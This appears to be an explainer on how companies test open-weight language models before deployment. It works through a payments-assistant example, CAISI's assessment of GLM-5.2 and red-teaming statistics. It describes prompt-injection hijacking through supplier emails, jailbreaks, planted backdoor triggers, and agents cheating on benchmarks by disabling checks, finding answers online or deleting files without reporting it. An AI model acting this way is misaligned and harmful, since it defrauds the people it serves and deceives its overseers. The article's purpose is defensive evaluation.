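# Pre-deployment checks for open-weight language models in companies

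## What does a company take on when it adopts an open-weight model?

An open-weight language model is a text-generating AI model whose weights anyone can download and run. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers adjusted during training; the smallest models have fewer than a billion and the largest nearly three trillion. Makers of closed models, such as Anthropic's Claude, don't release the weights, so customers send requests to a service that the maker runs or licenses. Companies choose open-weight models mostly to save money, though some also want to train a model further on their own documents or keep sensitive data on machines they control.

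A company that adopts an open-weight model takes on testing work that would otherwise fall to the model's maker. The maker of a closed model can test it together with the software and hardware that serve it. A company that runs downloaded weights, or rents them from a hosting provider, gets a model that its maker has, at best, tested under other conditions. The company therefore has to run its own tests, called pre-deployment checks, to find out whether the whole system is safe and reliable enough for the job before it handles real work.

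### What comes with the download

A typical release is a folder of files, and the weights take up nearly all the space. The folder also contains a description of the network's architecture, a tokenizer (which cuts text into tokens, the words and word fragments the model processes), a chat template, suggested settings, a licence and usually a model card, where the maker describes the model and reports some test results.

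Open-weight models seldom come with their training data. Gillin (2026), in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*, notes that developers need not release the data, source code or training methods, and that some licences restrict commercial use. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases with the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI and found that none included the data recipe the definition asks for. A company therefore cannot look up what its model was trained on and has to judge the model largely by its behaviour. Kulp (2026), in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, cites this as a reason to evaluate models rigorously, and adds that buyers should check where the files come from because a download can carry malware.

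The files may also differ from the ones the maker published. Many copies in circulation have been quantized, which means each weight is stored at lower numerical precision. A model with 70 billion weights needs about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 35 at 4 bits, so the smaller copy fits on much cheaper hardware, but it may behave worse. Other copies have been trained further. *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (Constellation Research, 2026) reports that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, counted more than 151,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models alone. Companies also make derivatives. Thomson Reuters built a document-review model on Qwen for work that previously ran on Claude, according to *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026). A company that does this becomes partly a model maker, and Alibaba's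 tests of the original no longer fully apply to the model it runs.

### One request, from message to reply

The accounts department of a manufacturing company might use an assistant with three tools, one to read supplier emails, one to look up purchase orders, and one to schedule payments. A clerk might ask it to pay the invoice that a supplier sent this morning, provided the invoice matches the order.

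The company's application first gathers the system prompt (the company's standing instructions), the clerk's message, and a tool schema for each tool. A tool schema is a machine-readable description of the tool's name, its arguments, and their types and allowed values. The chat template then arranges these parts into one sequence, with markers that show where each begins and ends, and the tokenizer converts the sequence into numbers. The model was trained on one particular arrangement. If the template departs from it, the software usually raises no error, and the model still produces fluent text, though the text may be worse.

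The sequence goes to the inference engine, the program that loads the weights and does the arithmetic. Common engines include vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp. The engine scores every token in the vocabulary on how well it would continue the text, then chooses one by sampling. Under the usual rule, a token with score z gets a probability proportional to e^(z/T), where T is a setting called temperature. If the top two tokens score one point apart and the rest are negligible, the leader is chosen about 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% at 0.5. At zero, the engine always takes the token with the top score. It appends the chosen token and repeats the process until it reaches an end marker or a length limit. At temperatures above zero, the same input can therefore produce different outputs, which does little harm in the wording of a greeting but can cause a serious error in a payment amount.

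To open an email, the model has to produce a tool call, a structured output that names a function and its arguments for other software to execute. A parser, usually part of the engine, finds the call by the markers that the model family uses and passes it to the application as data. If the parser is meant for another family, the call may end up as text in the reply, and no tool runs. If the parser succeeds, the application should check the call against the schema, execute it and add the result to the conversation. The whole conversation then goes through the template again.

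The clerk's one request takes four passes through the model if each call waits for the previous result: one to fetch the email, one to look up the order, one to schedule the payment and one to write the reply. Longer tasks take many more. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) studied traffic on a marketplace that gives developers access to many models. In October, the average request from automated agents contained 86,200 tokens, against about 3,500 for requests that looked human. Agents' requests are long because each new step usually resends the earlier material, including the instructions, any files and the output of previous tool calls. A misleading sentence in the supplier's email is therefore still in the payments assistant's input when the model produces the payment call two passes later.

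Engineers use "runtime stack" to mean everything between the model's weights and its answer: the inference engine and its version, the chat template, parsers, sampling settings, numerical precision, drivers and hardware.

### Who controls each layer

How much of that stack falls to the company depends on where the model runs.

| Layer | Closed model, maker's interface | Open weights, hosting provider | Open weights, own machines |
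|---|---|---|---|
| Training of the weights | Maker | Maker, or whoever modified them | Maker, or whoever modified them |
| Choice of copy and precision | Maker | Provider | Company |
| Chat template and parsers | Maker | Provider | Company |
| Engine, drivers, hardware | Maker or its cloud partner | Provider | Company |
| Sampling settings | Company, within the maker's limits | Company, within the provider's limits | Company |
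| Filters on inputs and outputs | Maker, plus any the company adds | Provider, if it has any, plus the company's | Company |
| System prompt, tool schemas, tool execution | Company | Company | Company |
| Test of the complete assistant | Company | Company | Company |

Whoever controls a layer can test it directly, and in the first seven rows that party is most naturally responsible for doing so. Everyone else sees the layer only through the model's answers. The last row is the same in every arrangement because no maker or provider knows the company's purchase orders or approval rules. Open weights add the middle rows to the company's work, including a class of faults that customers of a closed model rarely have to look for themselves.

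When a company uses an open-weight model through a hosting provider, responsibility is split between the provider and the maker of the weights, even though sending requests and receiving answers works much as it does with a closed model. The maker may have no say in how the provider serves the model. OpenRouter counted 131 providers on its platform in 2026, often with several offering the same model. Providers can use different engines, precision or templates under the same model name, so a company that buys through a marketplace should specify the provider as well as the model.

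Providers also differ in how they handle data. Morgan (2026), in *I'm the cofounder of the world’s largest platform to run open models*, describes a range from cheap services that train on whatever customers send to services that store nothing, and advises companies to get a provider's data policy in writing. Morgan's company, Ollama, has a commercial interest in open models, but the advice is sound. Companies can use the same request to ask which precision and engine version the provider uses and whether it will announce changes.

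Running the weights in-house removes that uncertainty but requires the most work. It also has a testing advantage that the other two arrangements cannot fully match, because the company can freeze the entire stack and nobody outside can alter or withdraw the model it tested.

### How common is this?

Vercel, which hosts web applications, runs a gateway through which developers send requests to many models. According to Gillin, open-weight models' share of the tokens there rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026, and heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026) puts it above 70% by October. On OpenRouter, the share rose from 31% in the first week of December 2025 to 78% in the week of November 23, 2026.

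Executives, however, described adoption by companies as limited. Scott Likens, global chief AI engineer at the consultancy PwC, told Kulp in August that open weights were a top topic with clients, but said, "I don't see it at scale at this point". Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, celebrated a record day for open-weight traffic that month but wrote that "enterprise adoption is still early", in a post quoted in *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026).

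Both accounts can be right, because one counts tokens and the other counts companies. At OpenRouter's averages, a thousand automated requests use as many tokens as almost 25,000 human requests, so a small number of heavy users can move the total. Price also raises the token share, because work that uses many tokens is the work most worth moving to a cheap model. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the 56% of tokens in August accounted for only 14% of spending. The share of customers is far lower. About one in eight enterprise customers of Vercel's gateway had an open-weight model in production in June, according to Constellation Research, which also warns against treating one gateway as the whole market. The expense platform Ramp, whose data Nolan cites, found that 6.1% of businesses that buy AI paid for a model-serving platform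 in July, up from 4.5% in January. Ramp's measure would miss a company that runs downloaded weights on hardware it already owns.

The traffic figures are also little help in telling who operates the models. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) says that the open-weight share covers four labs (DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai) that serve their own models at scale. Constellation Research expects companies to adopt open weights faster than self-hosting, which would make the middle column of the table the usual case.

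The executives' August remarks may already be dated. Databricks, a data-platform company, publishes an index based on thousands of enterprises that use its gateway. The open-weight share of tokens in that index rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in November, according to *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026). The comparison covers only models that Databricks hosts, but it represents ordinary large companies better than data from a developer gateway does, and it suggests rapid growth from a low start.

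### How the payments assistant can fail

The assistant can go wrong in at least six ways, and each calls for its own check.

| Failure | In the payments assistant | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer | It explains to a clerk how to split an invoice so that each part escapes the approval limit | Red-teaming: deliberate attempts to make the system fail |
| Unstable answer | It finds that an invoice matches the order, then finds the opposite when the clerk rewords the question | Prompt-stability tests with rewordings that leave the correct answer unchanged |
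| Misplaced confidence | It reports 95% certainty about matches that prove right seven times in ten | Calibration on the company's own invoices |
| Invalid call | It puts an amount with a currency sign where the payment tool requires a plain number | Validation against the tool schema, then a test of whether the call was the right one |
| Hijacked call | It follows an instruction hidden in a supplier's email and pays into a different account | Tests with hostile and faulty tool data |
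| Changed behaviour after an update | It used to query duplicate invoices, and after an engine upgrade it pays them | Regression tests against recorded earlier results |

Passing one check is weak evidence that a model will pass the others. The hijacked payment can satisfy the schema, since the fraudster's account number has the right number of digits. An assistant that is very well calibrated on genuine invoices may still fail to detect a forged one. The tools also differ in risk. The first two only read, while the third moves money, so a company with limited time should spend most of it on whatever can lead to a payment.

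### What exactly is under test

All of these checks apply to a configuration, which is the weights plus everything used to run them. A test result that lists only the model is incomplete, because a different template changes the model's input, and a different engine or precision can change the scores used in sampling. If a company tests the full-precision model on a rented server and then installs a 4-bit copy in its own data centre, it has not tested the configuration it uses.

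To make a result traceable, the reviewers need a record that would let a colleague rebuild the system. It should contain:

- the source and revision of the weights, with a cryptographic hash of every file (a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes), including any additional training the company applied;
- hashes of the chat template and tokenizer files;
- the inference engine's name and exact version, its launch options and the parsers in use;
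- the numerical precision of the weights, and of the engine's working memory where that differs;
- all sampling settings, including defaults that nobody chose deliberately, and the maximum output length;
- the full system prompt, with any text the application inserts, such as the date;
- the tool schemas, and the version of the code behind each tool;
- the type and number of processors, and the driver versions;
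- any filters outside the model, with their versions and thresholds.

A customer of a hosting provider cannot fill in every line. It can record the provider, the model identifier, the date and whatever the provider has confirmed in writing, and then send a small fixed set of prompts at regular intervals. If the answers shift by more than their normal variation, the customer has reason to ask the provider what changed.

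Many companies would first have to find out which of their models are open-weight. In a September survey of organisations with at least 100 employees, reported in VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026), 27% of the enterprises that answered could not say with confidence which ones were.

Records also go out of date quickly. Cawley (2026), in *Teams are moving to new models*, reports from Vercel's data that models have a half-life of six weeks. Among teams that sent more than ten million tokens through Vercel's gateway in both June and July, three in four changed at least a tenth of their mix of models between the two months. Vercel describes the switch as a one-line change, but it replaces the model that the company tested. Freezing the stack keeps records current for longer, but engines and drivers still need security patches even when the weights stay the same.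 After each such change, the company needs to add a new entry to the record and rerun at least the relevant tests.

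## How much can a company rely on evaluations that others have published?

A company can usually start its review from published test results. Government institutes, security firms and developers publish them for popular open-weight models, and some of these testers have skills and private test material that few companies could match. But the company has to work out how closely each tester's configuration resembles its own.

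A strong example is *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Z.ai, a Beijing company, released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, and CAISI completed its assessment on July 8.

### What CAISI tested

CAISI measured the model's general ability, its skill at cyberattacks, its safeguards against misuse and its resistance to agent hijacking, in which a model follows instructions hidden in data it reads. Z.ai had published scores for coding, science and mathematics but none for cyberattacks, safeguards or hijacking, so its material gave a buyer no evidence on hijacking, the risk that matters most for a payments assistant.

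For the hijacking test, CAISI put each model in a simulated office and hid attacks in made-up emails, calendar events and documents. It used 31 already public attacks and paired four attacker tasks with the three kinds of data, making twelve combinations. For each model and combination, it picked the attack that worked best on a set of practice cases and scored it on new ones. None of the attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

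Developers can train a model to resist attacks that are already public, so CAISI also ran an automated system that searched for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds of this search than the other open-weight models but fewer than the US closed models. This evidence is more limited because it comes from one attacker task and one kind of data, with five independent runs. The comparison is also uneven because CAISI tested the closed models with their makers' filters on and GLM-5.2 with no filters, as a company would run it if it added none. The filters may explain some of the gap, and a company can partly make up for that by adding its own.

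In CAISI's safeguard tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 single-message requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a plainly malicious purpose. It still refused most of them when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks (wordings meant to get past a refusal), and the jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed. But it never refused in ten tasks where a model works step by step, for up to 300 turns, to build an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw. On sensitive biology questions, it complied more often than the US models and less often than the other Chinese ones. CAISI scored only compliance and detail on these questions, so the result does not show whether the answers were correct.

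The difference between what a model says and what it does with tools matters outside cybersecurity too. An assistant might refuse to explain how to get an invoice past the approval limit and still make the tool calls that split the invoice, because no single call looks malicious. A company that tests only questions and answers would miss this.

CAISI describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because it tried only prompting. Anyone with the weights can also edit them to remove refusals, a technique known as abliteration, which CAISI did not test.

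### How CAISI ran the model

CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers with the settings recommended by the developer, Z.ai. It chose the FP8 version, which stores weights at 8 bits each, because Z.ai appeared to serve that version to its own users. It then reproduced two scores that Z.ai had published, one on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and one on the AIME 2026 mathematics exam. A bad chat template or a wrong setting would probably have lowered those scores, so reproducing them is an easy way to rule out gross errors before running more demanding tests.

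The check could have missed a fault that lowered the score by a point or two, because GLM-5.2's score of 91.4% on GPQA-Diamond had a standard error of 2 points. Neither exam requires tool calls, so a matching score doesn't show whether the parser that extracts them works. A company that copies the method should add a few dozen tool calls with known correct results.

A small part of the configuration, such as the answer format, can change a model's scores considerably. For its three mathematics benchmarks, CAISI used the answer format that Z.ai recommends, which asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Without that format, the scores were 5–10% lower. The best and worst of the five models that CAISI compared were less than 4 points apart on each benchmark, so leaving out the format would have lowered GLM-5.2's scores by more than that gap. A company's own system prompt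 is unlikely to follow the developer's format, in which case the published score is too high for that company's use.

### Why published scores can be too high

Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. In CAISI's figures, it scored below the older Opus 4.6, by a margin that varied with the benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of real software bugs, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and Opus 4.6 scored 79%. On PortBench, a private CAISI benchmark in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%.

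One likely reason is contamination, meaning that benchmark questions or answers got into the model's training data. A contaminated model can score well by recalling answers. Outsiders cannot check this directly when the developer keeps the training data secret, but much lower scores on private tests than on public ones are grounds for suspicion. But the evidence here is weaker than it looks, because PortBench also tests a different kind of work.

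According to CAISI (2026), DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as capable as US models released two months earlier in DeepSeek's own results, but in CAISI's tests, some of them private, it was level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks before it saw any results. A developer that picks its benchmarks afterwards can make its model look better by leaving out poor scores, even without contamination.

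Agents can also find the answers during the test. CAISI calls this solution contamination and treats it separately from leaks into training data. In a review of its own logs, it found that GPT-5 had searched the web for published solutions to hacking puzzles and submitted the answers. It also found models that satisfied the automatic grader without doing the task. For example, one model disabled the check that had exposed a bug instead of fixing the bug.

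Such cheating can change a result substantially. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and audited 1,518 transcripts. The models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% of the time without cheating, and 37.1% of passes involved cheating. Stern instructions against cheating reduced it but did not end it. An earlier CAISI audit had found cheating in just 0.3% of its logs on one of these benchmarks, though that is a share of all attempts rather than of passes. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes another case, in which Claude Opus 4.6 identified the benchmark it was taking, found the answers online and decoded them.

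Agreement between independent testers is stronger evidence than any single score. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, and CAISI both found GLM-5.2 about level with Opus 4.6 on short cybersecurity tasks. On longer tasks, AISI found it closer to the older Opus 4.5. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) supports this finding, reporting that GLM-5.2 solved none of the long attack scenarios in a test on which Opus 4.6 did better. A company whose assistant has to complete long chains of steps should give more weight to the results on long tasks.

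Buyers should also check what an assessment covers. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only cyberattacks, partly because of how the model was hosted at the time. It reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop the model from attempting to develop exploits, but it contains no hijacking test. It also scores GLM-5.2 at 24% on an exploit benchmark for which CAISI had reported 21.4% two weeks earlier. A gap of two or three points between published scores is therefore a poor reason to prefer one model over another.

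### What a company can copy

CAISI has more staff and computing power than most companies can spare for a review, but much of its method also works with a hundred test cases:

- Choose the tests and the pass marks before seeing any results.
- Reproduce a published score on the company's own servers first.
- Select attacks on one set of cases and score them on another, because an attack that did best on the first set may partly have been lucky.
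- Write some tests from the company's own material and never put them online.
- Test what the assistant does as well as what it answers.
- Read the transcripts, including those of tests the model passed. NIST (2025) urges evaluators to look for cheating in this way and to share what they find.

### What does not carry over

CAISI did not test GLM-5.2 through Z.ai's own service or any other hosting provider, and it warns that hosted versions may give different results, especially for security and safeguards. A provider's setup can make the model easier or harder to attack, so a customer cannot assume that a hosted version will be more secure than the one CAISI tested.

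A company that runs the weights itself matches CAISI's test setup more closely, but only if it also uses the FP8 version. CAISI also used its own prompts and tools to get these results. The simulated office contained email, calendars and documents. If a company's model can use a payment tool, an attacker has a different goal and the model has different instructions to process.

Published evaluations also stop being a reliable guide to a model's behavior once a company trains it further, even if only on its own invoices. Developers treat altered copies as a separate risk. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks, to find out how dangerous others could make the model. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes this test. The results are useful for deciding whether to release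 the weights, but a company can't use them to predict how its own invoice-trained copy will behave.

Results for one model also don't reliably predict results for another, even from the same developer. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security startup Gray Swan in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Both are closed models. The four open-weight models in the test cheated in between 16.6% and 44.1% of runs. In one run that Faisal describes, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and filed no report.

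The tracker's figures come from 25 scenarios and have wide margins of error. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. The figures are precise enough to separate 8% from 63%, but too rough to rank models with similar scores. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, although it also sells private tests to AI developers.

The tracker also shows that GLM-5.2's hijacking result does not hold for open-weight models in general. Eastmoney's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026) reports that open models did much worse than closed ones on Gray Swan's hijacking test. Over 15 attacks, the hijacking rate was 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, against 2.3% for the best closed model. A good result on one test also does not mean that a developer's models will do well on others. Z.ai, which develops GLM-5.2, was among the makers of the worst performers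 on the cheating test, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

Published results also go out of date quickly. By the end of October, Z.ai had a newer model, and *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that it had violated instructions during Irregular's tests. If a company moves from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3, CAISI's July results no longer cover the model it uses.

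### Is the file the developer's release?

Even a well-matched evaluation doesn't help if the company has downloaded a different model from the one tested. It is safest to start at the developer's website and follow its link to the official Hugging Face account, because anyone can open an account with a similar name. The company should then download one fixed revision, compute the hash of every file and compare the hashes with those listed for that revision.

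A matching hash shows that the files are the ones on the site, but not who put them there, because an attacker who has taken over an account can replace both the files and the listed hashes. A hash that the developer publishes elsewhere gives a second source. A digital signature is better still because it ties the file to whoever holds the signing key.

These comparisons don't work for copies that a third party has quantized or trained further, because those files are supposed to differ from the original. A company that needs a 4-bit copy can avoid the problem by downloading the developer's weights and quantizing them itself.

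Loading some model files can also run malicious code on the computer. Many older PyTorch weight files (such as those ending in .bin, .pt or .pth) use pickle, Python's general format for saving objects, which can contain instructions that run as soon as a program opens the file. The safetensors format holds only numbers and a description of their layout. GGUF, the usual format for llama.cpp, also stores data instead of Python objects, though a bug in the program that reads it could still create a security risk. Even if the weight files are safe, the rest of the download may not be, because some models come with their own Python code. Hugging Face's Transformers library runs that code only if the user allows it with the trust_remote_code setting.

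*PickleBall* (2025), which presents a safer way to load pickle files, cites reports of malicious models on Hugging Face. The site scans uploads for malware, but a clean scan doesn't prove that a file is safe, and *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites research on making poisoned pickle files harder to detect. A cautious company refuses pickle files, leaves `trust_remote_code` off unless somebody has read the code, and first loads a new model on an isolated machine without passwords or network access.

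### Can a company detect a planted backdoor?

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has trained into a model's weights and that appears only in response to a particular cue, called a trigger. It is harder to find than malware because the file contains only ordinary numbers. Proof that the files came from the developer does not rule out a backdoor, since the developer or somebody who tampered with the training data could have planted it.

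Ordinary safety tests are a poor way to look for backdoors. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) explains that researchers have trained models that behave well under evaluation but turn harmful when an innocent-looking detail, such as the current year, appears in the prompt. A test that never includes the trigger won't reveal the backdoor. *SilentCall* (2026) reports an experiment closer to the payments assistant, in which researchers trained an open-weight agent to add a hidden tool call that leaks data when a certain condition holds.

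Backdoor detection has improved. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a scanner that tries to make a model reproduce examples from its poisoned training data, then searches them for likely triggers. When the backdoor produced a fixed output, the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. But with only 13 clean models, a scanner that wrongly flags one in five would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading open-weight models, and the method may miss triggers that vary with context.

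Other methods give clues that a person has to follow up. The technique in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) produced phrases close to the trigger of a known backdoored model, but none of them activated the backdoor. If a model is a fine-tuned version of a known one, the changes to its weights may also help, and *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports reading a trigger from them. None of these methods can certify that a model is clean.

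A company should therefore scan a model from a little-known source if it can, and limit the damage a missed backdoor could do. For example, if the payment tool pays only accounts that a person has approved, a hidden call to pay any other account fails even if nobody has found the backdoor.

### Which results can narrow a shortlist?

Published results are more useful for ruling out models than for approving them. If public attacks often hijack a model in a simulated office, a company has good reason to choose another one or plan for strong guardrails. Even if the attacks fail there, the company still has to try them against its own tools.

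| Published result | Use for the shortlist | What the company must still test |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on public benchmarks | Drop models that are far behind; ignore gaps of a few points | Accuracy on its own task |
| Independent scores on private benchmarks | Rank the models that remain, if the tasks resemble its own | Accuracy on its own task |
| Hijacking tests | Drop or flag models that fail against public attacks | Hijacking with its own tools, data and filters |
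| Refusal of harmful requests | Flag models that comply easily | Questions and multi-step actions that its own rules forbid |
| Cheating rates | Avoid models with very high rates | Transcripts from its own tasks |
| Malware and backdoor scans of the same files | Drop files that fail | Hashes of the files it has actually installed |

A company usually has no published results to start from for prompt stability, calibration and tool calls, because these results depend on its own questions, invoices and tools.

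## How is a model tested for harmful answers, and what does an attack success rate mean?

Red-teaming for harmful answers means sending a model requests it ought to refuse, often in disguise, and counting how many get a harmful reply. The attack success rate is the share that do. It depends on the model, but just as much on who wrote the attacks, how many tries the attackers had, and who graded the replies. A company should settle these points before it starts testing, and look for them when reading rates that others publish.

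### Who would attack, and what could they get?

The testers first list who might misuse the assistant, what access each person has and how often they could try. For the payments assistant, the list might look like this, assuming the company also uses the model on a customer help page.

| Attacker | Access | Harm to test for | Tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee, such as a clerk | Chats under a personal login | Advice on splitting an invoice to escape the approval limit | Many, but traceable |
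| Customer | Chats on a public page, without tools | Another customer's prices, or abusive text under the company's name | Unlimited, unless the page sets a limit |
| Outsider, such as a false supplier | Sends emails that the assistant reads | A payment to the wrong account | As many emails as get past the mail filter |

The outsider never types to the assistant, so that attack needs separate tests with hostile tool data. Employees and customers attack through conversation.

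For each harm, testers need a written rule for what counts as a successful attack. "Helps with fraud" is too vague, because two graders could disagree about a reply that explains the approval limit. Under a better rule, a reply is harmful if it gives a workable way to split one invoice into parts that stay under the limit, and harmless if it only explains the policy.

Published test sets often lack such a rule. In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues examined 160 requests that another team had written to violate AI providers' usage policies. One was for tips on using adult dating apps. Only one of the ten requests about political activity clearly broke OpenAI's policy. A model that helpfully answers acceptable requests like these gets a poor safety score.

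### Choosing the attacks

Most attacks on a chat model fall into a few types. The attacker may claim a role or special authority, present the request as fiction or research, disguise the wording, split the request into harmless-looking pieces, or start innocently and escalate. A single-turn test consists of one message and one graded reply, while in a multi-turn test the attacker reads each reply and adapts the next message.

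Testers can also send the same requests without any disguise to see how much the attacks raise the failure rate. MLCommons, an industry consortium, makes this comparison in its jailbreak benchmark, and all 39 models it tested did worse under attack. The failure rate without an attack can also differ between versions of one model. In *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 failed 0.33% of the time without an attack and 9.60% with one. For a variant called V3.2-Speciale, the rates were 11.67% and 45.33%.

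Manual testing suits harms that depend on knowledge of the business. For example, an accounts clerk knows ways around an approval limit that an outside security tester probably doesn't. But manual testing is slow, so testers often give their best ideas to an automated attacker, a second language model that writes variations and uses the replies to write new attempts.

Automated attackers sometimes refuse to attack. In *ADVERSA* (2026), a very small experiment, such refusals used up 3 of the 10 possible attack turns against Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the model faced an easier test than planned. Testers should count only the attacks that reached the model.

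### Cisco's test of eight open-weight models

*Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025), a study from the networking and security company Cisco, shows how much multi-turn testing can change the results. The researchers sent each of eight models 1,024 single messages from a private collection. For the multi-turn test, they pursued each of 96 malicious goals with five strategies, in conversations that averaged five to ten turns.

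| Model | Single-turn success rate | Multi-turn success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large-2 | 21.97% | 92.78% |
| Meta Llama 3.3-70B-Instruct | 16.70% | 87.02% |
| Alibaba Qwen3-32B | 12.70% | 86.18% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 18.07% | 79.65% |
| Microsoft Phi-4 | 6.35% | 54.20% |
| Zhipu AI GLM-4.5-Air | 7.42% | 48.36% |
| OpenAI GPT-OSS-20b | 6.35% | 39.66% |
| Google Gemma-3-1B-IT | 15.33% | 25.86% |

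Every model did worse in conversation than in the single-turn test, by a factor of 1.7 to 8.5. The ranking also changed. A company that had run only the single-turn test would have preferred Phi-4 to Gemma, although Phi-4 failed twice as often as Gemma in conversation. Chang and colleagues suggest that Google's emphasis on safety may explain Gemma's result. But Gemma was also by far the smallest model, with about a billion parameters, and a model too weak to give a useful harmful answer will look safe on this kind of test.

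The exact percentages are less reliable than the general pattern. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, wrote the multi-turn attacks and graded the replies, and the study reports no check of those grades against human grades. The number of conversations is also unclear. The study gives 499 "across all models", but trying five strategies on each of 96 goals would take 480 conversations for a single model, so 499 may be the number for each model. If 499 is the total, each model had only about 62 conversations, and a rate near 50% would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way.

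Cisco sells AI security products, including the one used to run these tests, and the study recommends that companies use such products. This is a reason to check whether other researchers' results show the same pattern.

Cisco's later work shows exceptions. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) reports single-turn and multi-turn tests of 15 closed models. The attack success rate for Google's Gemini 3 Pro was 55 percentage points higher in multi-turn tests, but the rates for Amazon's three Nova models were 26 to 35 points lower. Turning on reasoning mode in xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast cut its multi-turn rate from 88% to 43%. A company should therefore run both kinds of test, with the settings it will use in deployment.

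### Results on newer open-weight models

Tests of 2026 models show a similar gap between fixed tests and attackers that adapt. *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which Superagent.sh carried out for the hosting company Ubicloud, compared these three open-weight models with Claude Opus 4.8. It first used public benchmarks, then an automated attacker that invented new attacks and changed its approach when they failed.

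| Model | Resistance on public jailbreak benchmark | Successful adaptive jailbreaks | Successful adaptive attempts to get harmful content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 1 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 5 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 99.5% | 2 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 93.5% | 9 of 12 | 9 of 12 |

Part of the gap comes from grading. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the adaptive test counted harmful material in the reasoning as a failure even if the visible answer was a refusal. The public benchmarks graded only the answer. This difference matters to a company only if its application shows or logs the reasoning, because people can then read the harmful material.

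Twelve attempts are also very few, so six successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 21% to 79%. As in CAISI's comparison, only the closed model had its maker's filters. The table is good evidence that a near-perfect benchmark score can hide serious weaknesses, but it gives little basis for ranking Kimi against Nemotron.

### How many tries did the attacker have?

If each try independently has a 2% chance of succeeding, the chance that 50 tries all fail is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64%. Two testers could therefore correctly report different success rates for the same model, 2% per try and 64% over 50 tries.

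Comparing attack success rates that count different numbers of tries has misled researchers. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a comparison on Llama 2 in which one attack method scored 89% and another 31%. The higher score counted the best of 392 replies to each request, while the lower score counted a single reply. With 392 independent tries, even a 1% chance per try gives a 98% chance of at least one success. In their own experiment, they sent a smaller Llama 2 model plain requests with no jailbreak, 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. Most of the elaborate jailbreaks in an earlier study of that model had scored below 60%.

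In practice, tries are rarely independent, because some requests are much more likely than others to get a harmful answer. The table below shows three models that each give a harmful answer on 2% of single tries, averaged over all requests.

| Tries per request | Every request has a 2% chance | Half have a 4% chance, half never succeed | 2% always succeed, the rest never do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
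| 10 | 18% | 17% | 2% |
| 50 | 64% | 44% | 2% |
| 200 | 98% | 50% | 2% |

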